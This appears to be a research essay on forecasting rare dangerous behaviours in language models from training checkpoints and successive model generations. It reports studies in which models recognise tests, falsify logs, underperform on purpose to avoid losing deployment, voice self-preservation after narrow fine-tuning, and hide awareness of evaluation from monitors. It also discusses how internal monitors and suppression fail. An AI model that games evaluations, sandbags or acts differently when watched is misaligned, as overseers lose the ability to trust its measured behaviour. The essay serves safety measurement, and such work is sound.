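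A model's total score can rise without improvement on the part that matters most for safety tests. In the runs that Inspect Evals reports, Claude 3 Opus got 94.9% on questions about whether it knows it isn't human, but only 51.6% on telling evaluation from deployment, where guessing gives 50%. Both probe studies used the same 400 questions about evaluation and deployment, and Manek's smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, got 77% of them right when the question was worded differently. That model is unlikely to understand its situation better than Claude 3 Opus, so the score probably depends a lot on the wording or on superficial clues.

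*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. It notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, so SAD may partly measure general ability. It gives more weight to tests by Phuong and colleagues (2025), in which models failed tasks that required situational awareness. Google DeepMind's evaluation has 11 tasks, too few to track gradual progress according to TakeOverBench. If each task is pass or fail, the smallest possible change in score is about 9 percentage points.

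### Awareness during one training run

Comparisons between models mix the effects of size, data and training methods. Following a single model through training avoids some of this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make it more capable, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds. OpenAI had not trained the model on these tests.

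The share remained zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't simply started calling everything an alignment test. The model also did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterward which a transcript came from. The rise may therefore reflect a greater tendency to think about tests rather than a greater ability to recognize them. In one scenario, the share rose when a high score would block the model's deployment but not when a low score would. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in a scenario about falsifying logs, the wider category of metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

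Although the model reasoned more about tests, its misbehavior fluctuated and ended close to where it began in a scenario where it could falsify a survey about its power-seeking. Awareness of being tested was therefore a poor early sign of misbehavior there. *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning about Reward* describes a simpler experiment in which the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as this kind of training went on.

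OpenAI's run doesn't seem unusual. Marius Hobbhahn points out in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Anthropic also reported a rise during the training of Claude Opus 4.5. He expects the same from any developer that trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

OLMo 3, a family with public copies from every stage of training, makes it possible to see which stage causes the change. After pretraining, it went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), direct preference optimization or DPO (learning from pairs of better and worse responses), and further training for reasoning. Heidari and colleagues measured the share of responses with any sign of evaluation awareness:

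| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of the increase came from signs that the judge rated as weak or ambiguous. For the larger model, clear cases fell from about 16 in 3,000 responses to about four, so whether measured awareness rose or fell depends on how awareness is defined.

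*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) used 444 harmful requests instead and looked only for explicit remarks in the chain of thought about being evaluated. The rate of such remarks changed abruptly between training stages. They appeared in about 1.2% of usable chains at the end of pretraining, were common during supervised fine-tuning, became much rarer after DPO, and increased again during reinforcement learning. Across ten reinforcement learning checkpoints, the average rate rose gradually by a factor of about 1.5, with similar fluctuations on five sets of requests.

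Bharadwaj and Kirk trace much of this to the training data. For the same 6,735 requests, 21% of the responses used in supervised fine-tuning mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred responses in DPO. The model seems to have learned part of the behavior by copying another model's reasoning. Such copying can't explain the later rise during reinforcement learning, and the responses from that stage aren't public.

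### The onset of broad misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire for self-preservation.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and saved copies of the open models every few training steps. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences on topics that included power-seeking and self-preservation, three times each, and a judge scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein compared the scores with those of a model trained on secure code, to exclude the general damage that any fine-tuning can do.

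In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the two models' scores stayed close until step 8 of 40, then separated sharply. By step 8, the model had learned 93% of the coding task. The average was also 93% over the seven runs that ended in misalignment. A developer who watched only progress on the coding task would have had no warning, but stopping early would have avoided most of the problem. The timing varied between runs of the same model. For example, Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 in one run but only until step 12 in the other.

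The judge used a graded scale, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this late onset. But rare cases could still have been missed in the averages. If 1% of completions had fallen from a score of 9 to 0, the average would have dropped by only 0.09, probably too little to notice. Schreiber and Goldstein call a copy safe when its average doesn't differ significantly from that of the secure-code model, so a copy from step 8 or earlier could count as safe and still seriously misbehave at a low rate.

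Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. The only other model with more than 200 billion parameters, DeepSeek's base model, became misaligned in one of two. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment. Other training data can produce misalignment in much smaller models, so 200 billion parameters isn't a general threshold. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on subtly wrong professional advice, and 29% of its answers in one run were misaligned.

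### Whether internal measures move first

The best evidence for an early internal signal comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). OpenAI split GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features and found one, called the "toxic persona", that is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. It then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad code or bad health advice. The feature became clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

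This would be a useful precursor, but the experiment compares models trained on different data rather than successive points in one training run. A score of 0% on 1,000 answers would also still allow a true rate of 0.3%, so a much larger sample might have shown that behavior and internal activity began to change together.

Nghiem and colleagues tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during training. They found directions in each model's activity for seven traits, including power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activity had moved along each direction. They used a statistical model fitted to earlier runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements, and their monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate passed 6%.

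The internal monitor missed four of 217 dangerous copies and raised false alarms on five of 251 safe ones. The training loss missed 47% of the dangerous copies. But the monitor rarely gave early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, four triggered the alarm before the sampled rate passed 6%, 16 triggered it at the same saved copy, and four triggered it afterward. The average lead was 0.4 steps.

This result is weaker evidence against internal precursors than it looks. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to predict the current rate, so early alarms counted as errors. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous. An early warning would also be most useful at rates far below 6%. To test for a precursor, researchers would have to fit the monitor to the rate several steps later and sample enough answers to measure rates well below 1%.

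According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that alignment deteriorated last during such training, after changes in style and persona had peaked. But a change in style is a poor warning sign by itself, because harmless fine-tuning changes style too. In OLMo 3, the probe could already separate tests from ordinary use after pretraining, when the models hardly ever mentioned tests. This internal distinction didn't predict when the models would later mention tests, or on which prompts.

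None of these studies tracked the log-probability of a misaligned answer through training. Doing so with forced-choice questions would take little compute and would show whether the late onset in DeepSeek-V3.1 began as a slow rise at probabilities too low for sampling to detect.

### Two models' warning

The value of measuring low rates is easiest to see in an example with invented numbers. Suppose three successive models show a dangerous behavior in 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of responses:

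| Model | Rate | Log-odds | Chance of at least one case in 300 samples | Expected cases in 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% | −9.2 | 3% | 3 |
| Second | 0.1% | −6.9 | 26% | 30 |
| Third | 1% | −4.6 | 95% | 300 |

A behavior might appear in 1 in 10,000 responses from one model, 1 in 1,000 from its successor and 1 in 100 from the model after that. A developer who takes 300 samples from each model has a 72% chance of seeing no cases in the first two, and can expect about three in the third. With 30,000 samples from each, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in the first. If new models come out every six months, the larger sample would probably reveal the behavior a year earlier.

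In the larger test, the log-odds rise by about 2.3 with each model. If the next increase is the same size, the fourth model will have log-odds of about −2.3, a rate of 9%. If it is twice as large, the log-odds will be about zero, a rate of about 50%.

The slope is uncertain because the first model produced only about three cases. If the developer extends the average step between the first and third models, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 5% to 16% for the fourth model. Larger samples would narrow this range, but they wouldn't help the developer choose between 9% and 50%, because that depends on whether the next step resembles the last two. Only more models, or more saved copies from training, can provide evidence about how much the steps vary.

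The judge's mistakes can also distort the slope. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, the measured rates become about 0.02%, 0.11% and 1.01%. The first step then shrinks to 1.7 while the second is still 2.2, so a steady trend appears to accelerate.

If a developer can't draw the extra 29,700 samples per model and uses log-probabilities or a faster estimation method instead, they would have to use the same method on every model.

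### What can break a trend

A new training method can change the rate more than several model generations do. In Heidari and colleagues' results for the larger OLMo 3 model, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a sign of awareness by 1.3. A developer who assumed that the next stage, DPO, would add the same amount would have forecast a rate of about 12%, but the measured rate was 3.8%. In the smaller model, the rate fell.

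Further training can also reverse a change quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 steps of training on secure code removed nearly all of GPT-4o's visible misalignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, by contrast, saw reasoning about rewards increase when safety-trained models received more capability training. Forecasters therefore have to compare models at the same stage of training, and their forecasts may fail if the developer changes the order or length of the stages.

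New tools can raise the rate of a behavior even when the model stays the same. Suppose an agent misuses a password in 1% of the runs in which it finds one. If it finds one in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the behavior rate is 1 in 100,000. If a better file-search tool lets the same agent find a password in 1 of every 5 runs, the rate becomes 1 in 500. The developer could have predicted this 200-fold increase by measuring separately how often agents find passwords and how often they misuse them, but not by extrapolating from earlier models. Running each new model once with the old tools would also show how much of a change in the rate comes from the model.

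Deliberate suppression is harder to deal with because the measured rate may fall while the underlying tendency remains. After o3's later training, metagaming in the scenario about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about tests. In another scenario, where the model could deliberately underperform to avoid losing its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Averaging the two scenarios would have hidden these opposite changes.

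A model can stop mentioning tests in its reasoning and still recognize them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model not to mention tests, and it could still infer from a prompt that it was in one nearly as well as before. If a developer did this to the fourth model in a series, the count of such remarks would drop to almost zero. Removing the remarks from the training data isn't a dependable solution either. Hobbhahn and his colleagues removed them before a short training run, and evaluation awareness still rose.

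Suppression inside the model can also wear off. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalizes a model during fine-tuning for using internal features linked to misalignment. The method worked well for one pass through the training data, but with longer training the misbehavior gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It may have returned through internal routes that the penalized features didn't cover. A monitor that tracked only those features could miss this, so developers also need to keep measuring behavior.

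### Acting on a trend

A safety framework, the document in which a developer commits to precautions, could set a fixed limit on a behavior rate. In the invented series, a 5% limit would stop only the fourth model. A rule requiring an investigation whenever the log-odds rose by more than 2 between models would apply from the second model, which has a rate of 0.1%. Small counts would cause false alarms under this rule, so it would also need a minimum number of confirmed cases.

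It is unclear whether any developer's framework contains such a rule, though developers do compare successive models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. This rating is a judgment about overall risk, not a measured trend in a rare behavior, and reporting a rise doesn't by itself commit a developer to act on it.
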